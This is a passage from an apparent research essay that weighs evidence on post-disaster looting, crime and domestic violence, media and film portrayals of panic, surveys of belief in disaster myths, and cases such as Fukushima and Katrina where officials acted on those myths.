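Chile has much better data. After the earthquake and tsunami of February 27, 2010, Sepúlveda and Ormeño asked mayors' offices whether anyone had looted a supermarket in their municipality during the following week. Supermarkets had been looted in 9 percent of the municipalities in their sample. They also found that police reports of burglaries in buildings other than homes rose 35 percent above the previous year's weekly average.

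The supermarket looting was usually a public event. In nine of ten news accounts that gave some idea of numbers, more than 40 people took part or the reporter called the group "massive". This is closer to Quarantelli's description of riots than to his description of disasters. Looting was more likely in municipalities that were poor, urban and damaged, and where bank branches had closed. Each additional percentage point in the poverty rate went with a 0.6-point increase in the probability of supermarket looting. The previous year's burglary rate made no difference.

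Burglaries in general, by contrast, increased by similar amounts in rich and poor municipalities, regardless of damage, and were most frequent where burglary had already been common. Sepúlveda and Ormeño concluded that ordinary people facing a temporary shortage had looted the supermarkets, while most other looting was plain crime. The earthquake struck just before payday, and in one badly damaged city the price of some staples reportedly rose by up to 200 percent.

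The municipal data on supermarket looting in Chile contain no information about individual looters, so they do not separate people who took food to survive from people who stole televisions. Not everyone took only food, according to a news headline cited by García Hombrados, which described people carrying off everything from milk to plasma televisions. Another explanation for the looting also needs caution. Milsten and colleagues attribute the trouble in the city of Concepción to low trust and weak community ties. Sepúlveda and Ormeño found less supermarket looting where there were more community organizations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for poverty, damage and urbanization.

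García Hombrados followed crime in Chile for longer, using seven yearly surveys of more than 25,000 urban households each. The surveys asked people about crimes they had suffered, including those they hadn't reported to the police. He compared the change in burglary in municipalities near the earthquake with the change in those far away. The distant municipalities show roughly what would have happened without an earthquake, provided that burglary would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups, as it had in the preceding years.

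Home burglary fell by 15 to 30 percent in the affected municipalities relative to the distant ones, and it stayed lower for all four years he studied. His evidence suggests the earthquake strengthened community life and led neighbors to organize against crime. Looting had occurred in 33 municipalities over a few days, sometimes with hundreds of participants, but the looters had mainly targeted shops and rarely entered homes.

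### Violence in the home

A study of Florida counties, which García Hombrados considers one of the better designed in this field, found that disasters tended to reduce property and violent crime in the year they struck but increased domestic violence. Neighbors who watch one another's houses may deter burglars, but they have much less control over violence inside the home.

Other studies also link disasters to violence by partners. Van Brown reports that requests for temporary restraining orders in Santa Cruz, California, rose by 50 percent after the Loma Prieta earthquake, as did calls for service after Hurricane Andrew. Boddy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Intersections of Intimate Partner Violence and Natural Disasters*, reviewed 27 quantitative studies and found an association across types of disaster and countries, but little methodologically sound research. Frailing (2016), in *Understanding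 crime in communities after disaster*, writes that many studies find an "exponential" increase, but that word overstates a rise of 50 percent, which is still serious.

Several studies found no increase in sexual or dating violence after disasters. *Association between public health emergencies and sexual and reproductive health, gender-based violence*, a review of research on adolescent girls, describes a survey of 447 girls in Texas after Hurricane Ike. Those who had been through the storm did not report significantly more dating violence than those who had evacuated. In a survey of 78 displaced girls in Haiti, about 22 percent reported sexual abuse before the earthquake and a similar share afterward, though the sample was small and the girls had to recall the earlier period. But another study of Haiti, which did not depend on police records, suggested that sexual assaults increased in the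 weeks after the earthquake. According to the television network A&E, researchers found no rise in sexual violence against female students at the University of New Orleans after Katrina.

The proposed causes include stress, lost income, unequal relations between men and women, and police who are too busy to respond. Crowded temporary housing could also contribute, but researchers have trouble separating its effects from those of the disaster itself. For example, one study in the review *Extreme events and gender-based violence* surveyed women who had been displaced by Katrina and were living in government trailer parks, 106 in 2006 and 314 in 2007.

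There is even less evidence about child abuse. Evidence Aid's *Child abuse in conflicts and disasters caused by natural hazards* (2024) summarizes a review that found only 11 relevant studies, and these cover wars as well as disasters. Van Brown reports that traumatic brain injuries in children, which she treats as the strongest indicator of abuse, increased after Hurricane Floyd. Hospitals can record these injuries even if no one calls the police, but some may have been accidental.

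### Are disasters changing?

Some researchers argue that the older findings no longer describe modern disasters. In a cascading disaster, one failure sets off another. In New Orleans, for example, Katrina overwhelmed the levees, the flood disabled much of the city, and emergency services failed. Van Brown argues that cascading disasters have become a new kind of problem because people now depend so heavily on infrastructure, and that looting, price gouging and violence are becoming more common in them. The longer a city goes without power, supplies or police, the more opportunity and reason people have to steal.

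She combines this with strain theory from criminology, which explains crime partly by the anger of people who can't reach ordinary goals by legitimate means. On her account, a disaster adds a sudden shock to poverty, discrimination and distrust of the police that have built up for years. Her two cases are Katrina and the New York blackout of 1977, which led to looting, fires and more than 3,700 arrests. New York's poverty rate was rising at the time, the city had nearly gone bankrupt two years earlier, and investigators had exposed corruption in its police force.

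The blackout is a strange example of a long disaster, because power was fully back the next day. It is much better evidence that conditions before a disaster matter than that duration does. Van Brown also chose two events in which she already knew crime had occurred, so her comparison can't show how often similar conditions lead to crime. She acknowledges that New York had no widespread crime during its blackouts in 1965 and 2003, even though it had poverty then too.

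Broader comparisons give mixed results. García Hombrados cites a study of Indian districts in which most types of property and violent crime rose in years with a disaster, unlike the pattern in Florida. A survey after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California found that people were no more likely than before to become victims of crime over the next two months. A&E describes a 2025 nationwide US study in which crime tended to fall after winter storms and rise after severe thunderstorms.

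Sheikhi, Javanbakhtian and Heidari (2025) reviewed the research on looting in *Looting and antisocial behavior after disasters*. Of 2,467 records, they found only eight articles that could answer their questions. They grouped the findings under four themes: socioeconomic status, social capital (the trust and ties within a community), the media, and prevention. They recommend that governments include looting in disaster plans and strengthen communities over the long term. Eight articles can suggest which conditions matter, but they are too few to establish a general rate of looting or show that it is increasing. Milsten and colleagues also found no definitive evidence of an increase, though they expect inequality, crowded cities and stronger hurricanes to make the conditions for looting more common.

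Researchers disagree less about how common fraud is. Quarantelli wrote that fraud sometimes occurs on a large scale during recovery, including false damage claims, illegally obtained relief supplies and contractors who don't do the repairs they promised. Frailing also reports that benefit fraud rises after disasters, and that it is less common when benefits are harder to get. Most of these crimes happen after the first few days.

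### Why the rates are hard to measure

Only a few American states treat looting as a separate crime, so researchers usually count burglaries instead. Burglary counts are easier to compare, but they include ordinary break-ins. Police may also record crimes differently after a disaster. After Katrina, New Orleans police filed nearly half of all looting complaints under the code "21K" (21 for lost or stolen property, K for Katrina). Officers often couldn't tell whether missing property had been stolen or washed away.

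Evacuation makes the figures even harder to interpret. Suppose a city of 400,000 people normally has 400 burglaries a month, or one for every 1,000 residents. If a hurricane reduces the population to 100,000 and burglaries fall to 200, the number of burglaries has halved but the rate per resident has doubled. Neither figure alone shows how likely an empty house was to be burgled. Evacuation can also make theft easier. In Houston, burglary and car theft rose around the time of Hurricane Rita, when officials ordered an evacuation, but did not change around the time of Katrina, when they did not.

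Owners may not discover a theft until they return. In New Orleans, one police officer said most of the looting happened in the first week, while another official said looting was low that week and spiked when the city reopened. Both could be right if returning owners were reporting earlier thefts.

Witnesses also disagree about what counts as looting. The first of those officers estimated that 75 percent of cases involved people taking things they needed to stay alive. An evacuee thought that 80 percent of looters had taken luxury goods. Barsky and colleagues found no accepted line between looting and taking necessities, so one officer might arrest someone another would ignore. Some people shared what they took with other survivors. Insurance claims can also hide thefts, because a business may report missing stock as a loss from the disaster.

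Sexual assaults are especially likely to go unrecorded. Frailing notes that a victim may have no working police office where she can report an assault, and that police in the place she has evacuated to may refuse to take a report of a crime committed elsewhere. Surveys of victims avoid some of these problems. In Chile, people reported only about half of the offenses to the police, so a change in police figures alone could have reflected a change in reporting rather than in crime.

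### What to expect after a disaster

After most disasters in wealthy countries, looting is likely to affect a small minority of properties, and many more people will hear rumors of looting than will have anything stolen. Murder and other public violence usually do not surge in the first days. Widespread looting becomes a realistic possibility when several conditions coincide: severe destruction, shortages of basic supplies, deep poverty or inequality, high crime beforehand, and police who are absent, ineffective or corrupt. Shops are then at greater risk than homes, and most people nearby may still be helping one another.

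None of these conditions makes looting certain, and there is too little evidence to assign a reliable probability to any combination of them. Estimates for poorer countries should be even more cautious, because researchers have less data and the Indian study found increases in crime. Domestic violence needs a separate forecast, since it may rise even where burglary falls.

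## Where do the myths appear in text, and who believes them?

Disaster researchers long blamed the news for the myths without checking what newspapers printed. Surveys showed that most people expected panic, helplessness and looting and learned about disasters from the news, so the researchers inferred that the news had caused these beliefs. Goltz (1984), in *Are the news media responsible for the disaster myths?*, called this evidence largely indirect and examined how two Southern California newspapers had covered four earthquakes. His preliminary results gave little support to the idea that disaster news emphasizes social breakdown.

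In *Local and National Media Coverage of Disaster*, Wenger and Friedman (1986) re-examined Goltz's findings, added coverage of Hurricane Alicia, and concluded that the news does contain mythical elements. Both conclusions can be true. For example, if a newspaper mentions looting in one story out of ten and describes neighbors helping each other in the rest, its coverage contains the myth but is not dominated by it.

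The result also depends on how researchers classify a story. One of the earthquakes in Goltz's sample struck Algeria. A news agency story about its aftermath, *Looters shoot soldier in quake-stricken city*, cited unnamed "reliable sources" as saying that looters in El Asnam had shot a soldier who surprised them at a ruined bank. The story also quoted the official Algerian news agency, which called reports of looting in the area "totally unfounded", but someone who read only the headline would miss that denial. A researcher could count this as a looting story, a denial of looting, or both.

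Later studies found that newspapers were mostly accurate, with looting as the main exception. Fischer (1999), in *Hurricane Georges*, judged coverage of that storm on the Mississippi coast "largely accurate", except that reporters dwelt on looting and on price gouging, for which police had made no arrests. *Hands off my property!*, a University of Delaware thesis on Hurricanes Frances, Ivan and Jeanne, found fewer mentions of looting in newspapers than earlier studies had. International newspapers reported it most and local ones least. This may be because local reporters can check the shops themselves and their readers would notice a mistake. The thesis also found that crime fell in many places during the hurricanes but rose in some, so some of the looting stories may have been true.

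Accurate stories can add up to a misleading picture because newspapers choose which disasters to cover. In *Seismic risk*, Le Texier, Pécout and Grasland searched 320,888 articles that 32 newspapers published in 2015. Of the year's 1,559 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, three received 71 percent of the earthquake coverage. Suppose 100 disasters strike in a year and mass looting follows one. If newspapers print 1,000 stories about that disaster and 10 about each of the others, about half the stories will concern a disaster with mass looting, even if every story is accurate. A language model trained on those stories would learn from text with the same proportions.

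### Hurricane Katrina

Coverage of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is the best-documented case of news misreporting how people behaved in a disaster. In *Metaphors Matter*, Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006) collected New York Times, Washington Post and New Orleans Times-Picayune stories about victims and the official response from August 29 to September 11. They argue that reporters first described the city as if it were having a riot and later as if it were a war zone.

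On September 1 the New York Times wrote that "looters ran wild", and the next day it cited the police superintendent's claim that armed thugs had taken over the convention center, where many people were sheltering. The Times-Picayune described gangs robbing people in the street and stealing guns. Other reports, which later proved groundless, described multiple murders, child rape and people dying of gunshot wounds in the Superdome, the stadium that served as the main shelter.

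Many of the worst claims came from officials, so reporters who repeated them were quoting the people who should have known best. *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades* (Sun, 2013) reports that the police superintendent said "little babies" were being raped in the Superdome. The mayor, Ray Nagin, told Oprah Winfrey's television audience that survivors had sunk into an "almost animalistic state" after days of watching killings and rapes.

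Corrections came slowly. On September 11, two weeks after the storm, the Boston Globe ran an article in which sociologists questioned how much looting and mayhem had taken place. The same day, the New York Times reported that violence inside the convention center had been worse than previously described. The blog post *Disaster Myth Buster 1* (2012) quotes the Times-Picayune as writing, four weeks after the storm, that few of the widely reported atrocities "have been backed with evidence". A committee of the US House of Representatives later wrote that "if anyone rioted, it was the media", and concluded that many stories of rape, murder and lawlessness were unsubstantiated or false.

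Tierney and colleagues provide good evidence that major newspapers printed such stories. Their evidence of how common the stories were is weaker, because they chose examples they considered typical and did not count how many articles mentioned violence, rescue or neighbors helping each other. Some of their most lurid examples come from opinion columns, including one by Maureen Dowd that called the city a "snake pit of anarchy". They acknowledged that nobody yet had solid data on how much looting occurred. Burglary in New Orleans did rise sharply after the storm, so the looting reports were better founded than the stories of murder in the Superdome.

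Newspapers and television stations do not always repeat these mistakes. Media Myth Alert's *For the media, Harvey was no Katrina redux* (2017) found few if any comparable errors in coverage of Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston that year. It attributes this partly to officials in Texas being more credible, better informed and more restrained than those in Louisiana had been during Katrina. This explanation fits the Katrina record, in which officials supplied many of the false stories, but the piece is a media critic's judgment and does not rest on a count of articles.

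### Films and fiction

Researchers have studied disaster films less thoroughly than the films' reputation would suggest. Quarantelli (1980) described *The Study Of Disaster Movies* as a pilot study, acknowledged that it fell short of what he had intended, and called for more systematic research. Tierney and colleagues cite Mitchell and colleagues (2000) as evidence that such films perpetuate the myths. Mitchell and colleagues looked for five common myths in eleven films about tornadoes, volcanoes, asteroids and other hazards, and found the messages mixed and often inconsistent. The same film can show both a screaming mob and strangers digging out survivors.

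Eleven films are a small sample of the genre. *The landscape of disaster film, 2000–20* (2022) covers 173 films and shows that most depict natural hazards or global catastrophes, although films about monsters and smaller disasters are more popular. A count like this describes the hazards on screen, which are easier to classify than the behavior of crowds. Researchers also seem to have neglected survivalist and post-apocalyptic novels, whose premise is often the collapse of society. These books probably contain more looting and violence than news reports do, but measuring the difference would require a comparable analysis.

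The disaster expert Samantha Montano, interviewed in Script Magazine's *Beyond Spectacle*, lists panic, chaos, looting and violence among the disaster genre's inaccurate stereotypes. She thinks disasters offer writers plenty of other material. But screenwriters need conflict, and they can create it more quickly with a mob than with a well-run shelter.

### Belief in panic

The highest figures for belief in panic come from Israel. For *Unraveling myths*, Alkalai Tavori and Adini (2024) surveyed 516 police officers, firefighters and emergency medical workers and 504 members of the public in late January and early February 2024. Respondents rated their agreement with 25 statements about behavior in emergencies, 19 of which the researchers considered misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of each group that agreed highly or very highly with seven of the statements.

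| Statement | First responders | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Panic is common during disasters | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| Disasters require massive law enforcement | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| People behave selfishly in evacuations | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| Giving out minimal information reduces panic | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| Looting is common | 53.1 | 52.6 |
| Key workers often fail to turn up | 46.5 | 54.4 |
| Disasters bring a high level of violence | 32.4 | 29.6 |

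The responders held these beliefs despite their professional experience. Sixty-nine percent of them had direct experience of disasters, compared with 16.5 percent of the public, and almost two-thirds had received disaster training in the previous five years. Yet slightly more responders than members of the public said that panic was common, though the two groups' average scores on that statement were almost identical.

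These percentages probably overstate how many Israelis firmly believe in mass panic. The questionnaire did not define panic, so people who took it to mean fear could agree. Most of the 25 statements were misconceptions, which inflates the results if some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. The researchers recruited responders by asking participants to pass the survey on to colleagues, which does not produce a representative sample. The survey also took place less than four months after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and its instructions listed terrorist attacks among the emergencies to consider.

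A British survey gives a clearer idea of what people mean by panic. In *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, Drury, Novelli and Stott (2013) surveyed 448 police officers, civilian safety professionals, football stewards, students and other members of the public. They broke mass panic down into separate beliefs, such as that fear is contagious or that people become selfish. Participants rated each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), so 4 was neutral.

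The police and safety professionals were close to neutral on the general claim that crowds panic in emergencies, averaging 4.07 and 3.86. The stewards, public and students agreed with it, with averages of 5.30 to 5.77. All five groups believed in contagion. Only the public agreed that people in crowds become selfish, and only weakly, with an average of 4.39. The police and students rejected the idea. All five groups also agreed that crowds cooperate, that survivors perform acts of heroism and that emergencies bring people together.

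Many of these British respondents therefore believed only part of the myth of mass panic. They believed that people panic, but not that they abandon one another. The Israeli respondents came closer to believing the whole myth, since about 81 percent of both responders and the public expected selfish behavior in evacuations. Even so, the responders were more likely than the public to agree that disasters increase solidarity. People can evidently expect both selfishness and solidarity, and draw on one belief or the other depending on the question.

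In the British survey, people's beliefs about disasters were correlated with their preferences for managing emergencies. Belief in civil disorder accounted for 23 percent of the variation in support for coercive crowd control, and belief in mass panic accounted for 19 percent of the variation in support for restricting information. On average, though, all five groups disagreed with restricting information. Most Israeli respondents thought that giving out little information reduces panic, but this doesn't mean they would recommend it.

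### Different countries, different myths

Drury, Novelli and Stott also summarize two earlier surveys of professionals. Fischer and Drain (1993) found that local emergency management directors in one Midwestern US state believed that people panic and become helpless in disasters, but also that survivors usually behave altruistically. In Italy, Alexander (2007) surveyed people training in emergency management. They were more skeptical of the myths than a comparison group of American students, but both groups considered panic and looting natural reactions to a disaster.

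All five British groups rejected the myth of helplessness, with averages between 2.88 and 3.38. Drury, Novelli and Stott suggest that this myth may be peculiar to North America. That is possible, but the two surveys took place about twenty years apart, used different questions and reached people in different jobs. Some American professionals also reject a myth that is popular elsewhere. *Disaster Myth Buster 1* mentions a 1990 poll in which a majority of emergency managers agreed that looting rarely occurs before or after a disaster, while about half of the Israeli responders in 2024 thought it was common.

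Crime is especially prominent in the Japanese research. Nogami (2015), in *The myth of increased crime in Japan*, asked 600 people online which crimes they thought would increase after a disaster. Respondents expected increases only in theft, fraud and looting. This belief is narrower than the idea that all order collapses, and the expectation about fraud is largely correct.

A survey after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan shows how people can apply such a belief to a particular group. Ryall reports in *Rumours after 2011 Japan earthquake pinned blame on Chinese, Koreans* that a professor at Tohoku Gakuin University surveyed 770 residents of the three worst-hit wards of Sendai. Of these residents, 51.6 percent had heard rumors of foreigners committing crimes in the disaster area, and 86.2 percent of those who had heard the rumors believed them. Nearly everyone who had heard the rumors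 had heard about looting. Yet recorded crime in the affected areas fell that year.

Japanese people may find panic as plausible as people elsewhere do. A survey of 300 people after the 2011 disaster found belief in five myths, including panic, psychological shock, looting and increased crime. Some of the apparent difference between the countries arises because researchers in Japan have asked more about crime, while researchers in Britain have asked more about crowds. A fair comparison would require asking similar samples in each country the same questions, with the same definition of panic.

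### Why the myths persist

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. A vivid report makes looting easier to recall, so more people mention it as a typical problem in disasters, and their remarks make it easier for others to recall. Sun calls this process an availability cascade and uses it to explain disaster myths. It can begin with a true story, because a true report of looting is as memorable as a false one.

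News organizations spread the myths faster by copying one another. In *Research about the Mass Media and Disaster*, Scanlon traced all the false reports of panic after the 1973 Swedish nuclear-accident broadcast to one unsubstantiated report. In it, a regional correspondent in Malmö described people heading south in their cars with their valuables. Reuters carried the story around the world, and members of the Swedish parliament asked how to avoid similar panics in future. Scanlon thinks journalists accepted the report because they already believed that people panic in a crisis.

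Television coverage also favors chaos because producers try to keep viewers watching by promising more about the most dramatic story in the next segment, as SSRC's *Finding and Framing Katrina* explains. Reporters arrived in New Orleans assuming that looting would be extensive and disorder inevitable. Television stations repeated the same footage of looters continuously, according to Tierney and colleagues, so viewers could see one theft dozens of times.

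Some common ways of reporting looting make the belief that it follows disasters almost impossible to disprove. Reporters often announce that the National Guard has arrived to prevent looting. If looting occurs, it confirms the belief, and if none occurs, the Guard gets the credit. Reporters may also present a community without looters as a remarkable exception. Photographs of hand-painted signs reading "you loot, we shoot" mainly show how strongly residents disapprove of looting, but they look like evidence of a crime wave.

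Most reporters also know little about the research. The sociologist Shirley Laska told a congressional subcommittee that she had spent many hours on the phone with reporters after Katrina, and that most of them lacked even a basic understanding of how societies respond to disasters. News organizations often employ science reporters but almost never a specialist in disaster behavior. Universities have done little to fix this. Scanlon found that disaster researchers and journalism scholars rarely cite each other, and that journalism scholars seem unaware that the media spread misconceptions about disasters.

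Racial stereotypes probably also influenced the Katrina coverage. Captions on widely circulated photographs described Black people as "looting" goods and white people doing the same thing as "finding" them. Tierney and colleagues go further and argue that the myths persist because they serve elites by justifying strict social control and a larger role for the military. Their examples are consistent with this argument, but they also fit the simpler explanations. A reporter who wanted a dramatic story and one who favored military control could have written the same article about armed gangs. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare coverage across news organizations with different politics or fact-checking rules.

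The myths also appear in text by organizations that people have good reason to trust. In 2005 the American Red Cross ran a campaign themed "I can't stop a [tornado, flood, fire]... but I can stop panic", which implied that disasters inevitably cause panic. Drury, Carter and colleagues find the idea of "mass panic" in everyday conversation, computer simulations and some official guidance. Language models' training text can therefore include the idea in formats that look more authoritative than a film script.

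### Rumors, fake footage and stockpiling

Social media have made it easier for people to spread rumors about criminals without the help of a reporter or an official. After the earthquake on Japan's Noto peninsula in January 2024, users claimed that gangs of foreign thieves had come to the area and that people were looting evacuation centers. *Telling Real from Fake in Disaster Times* calls these claims unfounded. It also reports that videos of the 2011 tsunami that users passed off as new received several million views.

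People who want to fake a disaster can now generate new scenes with AI instead of reusing old footage. The effect on beliefs about behavior should depend on what a clip shows. A fake video of a wave hitting a real town misleads viewers about the event, but one of a crowd smashing shop windows also gives them false evidence about how people behave. That impression could last after they learn the clip was fake. The risk is plausible, but researchers do not seem to have tested it.

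Many of the most popular rumors concern the event itself. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) looks back at the 2023 Maui wildfires, which killed more than 100 people. Thousands of people shared posts claiming that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon. Other accounts claimed that the federal disaster agency would seize the homes of residents who applied for aid. Such rumors can do serious harm, for example by discouraging people from applying. But someone who believes the energy weapon claim may still expect neighbors to help one another.

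In November 2026, news organizations described a wave of stockpiling as panic, as in the AFP story *Global disaster misinfo fuels panic-buying at chain stores* (The Korea Times, 2026). Social media users had linked government advice on emergency supplies to false claims of a coming world war. The investment firm Mizuho Securities found a spike in sales of emergency supplies at Costco, and sales of tinned food at the British supermarket chain Iceland briefly rose by 40 percent in late October.

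The British government had launched a campaign on October 22 to encourage households to prepare for emergencies, and had advised them to keep at least three days' worth of essentials. A household that bought extra tins that week may have believed the rumors or followed the advice, and we can't tell which from sales figures. As in the toilet paper example, a little extra buying by many households could account for the whole rise. The story quotes experts who distinguish sensible preparation from rumor, but "panic-buying" is the word in the headline, and newspapers in many countries print AFP's stories.

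### Does any of this change what people expect of others?

There is some evidence that films can influence beliefs about behavior. In a doctoral study completed in 2023, the researcher asked 121 people what they expected in disasters and examined whether watching a disaster film changed their answers, including six weeks later. Several expectations shifted, and the results for looting were statistically significant. But the sample was small, and the researcher acknowledged that current events might have affected the participants. Montano is more cautious, saying only that she and her colleagues "suspect there are consequences".

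The evidence on news consists mostly of correlations, and they are inconsistent. In the survey of 300 Japanese people, how strongly people believed the myths was associated with information from public sources, such as television and internet news sites, but not with information from private sources. This does not show that the news changed their minds, because people who already expect disorder may also watch more disaster news. *Negative misconceptions about disaster behaviour through availability cascades* (Nogami, 2019) examined whether secondhand information produces the myths and whether anxious people are more susceptible. In a review of research on communication, social media and anxiety, Alkalai Tavori and Adini report that Nogami found no significant associations. They conclude that media influence, cognitive biases and personal and cultural factors together explain very little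 of why some people believe the myths more than others.

Weak correlations do not prove that the media have no influence. If nearly everyone in a country has seen the same films and news footage, differences in how much each person watches may have little effect on what they believe. People who rarely watch television still hear about looters from friends who do. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to see accurate coverage, coverage that repeats the myths, or none, and asking them weeks later what they expect in a different disaster.

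Evidence about social media is even weaker. In the Sendai survey, most people who had heard rumors about foreign criminals believed them, but the survey did not establish whether they came to expect more crime in disasters generally. There seems to be no survey of even this basic kind on AI-generated footage.

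## What has happened when officials acted on the myths?

An official who expects panic may hold back a warning, and one who expects looting may send rescuers to guard shops. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026) reviewed the research on whether police, firefighters and other responders make such decisions in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*. They searched five databases, then checked the references of the articles they kept and newer work that cited them. They examined 859 items and included 21, of which 14 discuss the belief in panic.

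The review concludes that the myths significantly influence emergency decisions and push responders toward command and control, in which police-like or military-like bodies run the response from the top and treat the public as something to manage. But of the 21 works reviewed, 13 are theoretical or conceptual papers, six are qualitative studies, one is quantitative and one uses mixed methods. To be included, each work also had to discuss how myths influence decisions, so a study of commanders who believed in panic but issued prompt warnings anyway would probably have been left out. The 21 works can therefore explain how a myth might lead to a bad decision and give examples, but they can't show how often this happens.

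### Do people who believe the myths prefer different responses?

Only one of the 21 works, a 2013 British survey by Drury and colleagues, tested whether belief in the myths is associated with different choices about how to respond. Its 448 respondents also answered questions about how the authorities should manage an emergency. The table gives each group's average answer on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and higher numbers mean stronger agreement.

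| Recommended practice | Police | Safety professionals | Stewards | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use coercion to keep order | 3.95 | 4.02 | 5.63 | 4.89 | 4.26 |
| Restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |
| Leave the response to experts alone | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.70 |
| Rely on survivors' initiative where necessary | 5.12 | 5.02 | 4.38 | 4.71 | 4.67 |

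Across the five groups, people who believed more strongly in panic or disorder tended to favor stricter control. People whose belief in mass panic was one standard deviation above average tended to support restricting information 0.43 standard deviations more than average, or roughly 0.6 of a point on the scale. Belief in mass panic also predicted support for leaving everything to experts, but belief in helplessness did not.

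Five beliefs about the public's resilience, such as that survivors cooperate, together accounted for 25 percent of the variation in how strongly respondents agreed that survivors can organize their own escape, while the three myths accounted for only 2 percent. An official who learns that crowds rarely panic may therefore still not think of using survivors as helpers, unless someone also explains how much survivors usually do.

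One of the questions on coercion exaggerates the link between support for coercion and belief in the myths. Respondents had to agree or disagree that "the tendency of crowds to panic" makes a strong response from authority necessary, so anyone who denied that crowds panic had a reason to disagree, whatever they thought of strong authority. The survey also recorded only opinions, and as the British Psychological Society pointed out, it is unclear how well these match what the professionals would do in a real emergency.

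Of the five groups, British police were the most opposed to restricting information and the most willing to rely on survivors. Their opinions alone would make them the least likely to hide a danger from the public, but they also follow plans and procedures that other people wrote. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues argue that much of the myths' influence comes indirectly, through training, exercises and official doctrine. For example, Drury and colleagues report that some official guidance on decontaminating people after a chemical or biological attack refers to "rowdy" and "panicking" crowds and recommends "control". An officer who follows that guidance acts on the myth even without believing it, as would an AI system that used the guidance to draft a plan.

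### Radiation forecasts at Fukushima

Researchers often cite the Fukushima nuclear accident as a case of officials withholding a warning because they feared panic. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 crippled the plant, a Japanese government computer system called SPEEDI began to forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material. The government did not release the data until March 23. In the meantime, many residents near the plant fled to areas under the radioactive plume, according to *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data*. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues write that the government justified the delay by saying the forecasts could provoke panic, and that it apologized in May.

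The government's own Investigation Committee gave a different reason in *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*. The plant had lost its outside power, and the link that should have sent reactor data to SPEEDI failed. SPEEDI's operators did not know how much radiation was escaping, so they assumed a token release of one becquerel per hour. The resulting maps showed which way the radioactive material would travel but not what dose people would receive. The agencies that received the maps thought they were useless without doses, so they did not use them to plan evacuations or even consider publishing them. The committee judged that the maps would still have helped in deciding which direction people should go.

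If an agency never considered publishing a map, fear of panic cannot be the reason it didn't publish it. Disorganization also contributed. The governor of Fukushima told a parliamentary inquiry that his officials had overlooked the forecasts among many other documents, and *Fukushima governor apologizes for radiation forecast fiasco* reports that they immediately threw most of the data away.

There is also evidence that fear of panic played a part. APLN's *Fukushima* reports that government officials later said they had feared panic and a chaotic evacuation, and had worried that the calculations might be wrong. They said this after the event, when fear of panic may have sounded like a better reason than not understanding the maps. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan, utility at fault for response to nuclear disaster, report says*, an article on the Investigation Committee's findings, says that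 ministries feared a national panic, failed to pass on critical information and used language that played down the crisis. The fear may explain the ministries' language better than it explains what happened to the forecasts.

Another cause was regulators' long-standing complacency and reluctance to alarm the public. Harvard Gazette's *Japan's mistakes* (2012) attributes this finding to Yoichi Funabashi, whose foundation ran an independent review of the accident. Officials had assured people that Japanese nuclear plants were absolutely safe. APLN reports that, because of these assurances, nobody had intended to use SPEEDI in a real accident. It quotes the independent review's description of SPEEDI as one of several "shiny security baubles" meant to win support for nuclear power. Officials may therefore have been unprepared to warn people during the accident because they had been reluctant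 to alarm them beforehand.

Earlier publication would not have helped everyone. From 9 p.m. on March 11 until 5 a.m. the next day, SPEEDI predicted that the wind would blow radioactive material out to sea, so residents who went inland that night were going the right way. The forecasts became more important when the wind changed. On the evening of March 15, a monitoring car in the town of Namie measured 330 microsieverts per hour. At that rate, a person would receive a typical year's dose of natural radiation in about seven hours. Estimating the harm from the delay would require knowing which routes people took, what doses they received, and where they would have gone if they had seen the maps.

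### Rescuers and looters in New Orleans

Fear of looting can cause deaths more directly, because police guarding stores cannot search flooded houses. On September 1, 2005, three days after Hurricane Katrina struck, Louisiana governor Kathleen Blanco called off search and rescue and redirected emergency services to deal with looting. She warned that troops back from Iraq were ready to shoot looters. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, had similarly suspended search and rescue after the 1964 earthquake and hastily sworn in extra officers to deal with the crime they expected.

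The Katrina order was based partly on fact, since burglary did rise. But the false stories of murder and armed gangs could have hindered rescues even without an order. A boat crew that believes gangs are shooting at rescuers may wait for armed protection, even if the only crime nearby is theft from an empty shop.

Alkalai Tavori and colleagues rely largely on Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski's study of news coverage for their claim that officials diverted people and equipment from rescue to law enforcement in New Orleans. The study is scholarly, but newspaper stories are better evidence of what officials announced than of where each rescue team went. An order from the governor would not necessarily have stopped every federal crew or private boat. To estimate how many people died because of the order, researchers would need to know which crews stopped, for how long, and how many of the people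 they would have reached died in that time.

### Armed escorts for aid

When officials think survivors are dangerous, they may refuse to send supplies without an armed escort. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues, citing Sun's 2010 article *Disaster Mythology and the Law*, warn that this "escort-first" policy can delay food, water and sanitation. They do not report how long any delivery waited. Escorts accompanied food trucks in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, but people there also attacked some aid deliveries, so the escorts were not simply a response to a myth.

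A made-up example shows how requiring escorts can delay aid. Suppose an agency has 40 truckloads of water and four escort teams, each of which can accompany two trucks a day. Delivering all the water with escorts takes five days. If the agency instead sent every truck on the first day without an escort and thieves stopped one in twenty, 38 loads would arrive that day. The agency might still insist on escorts if the attackers were likely to kill drivers. But that decision requires an estimate of the danger, and an official who assumes that disasters turn people into looters will probably overestimate it.

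### Volunteers turned away

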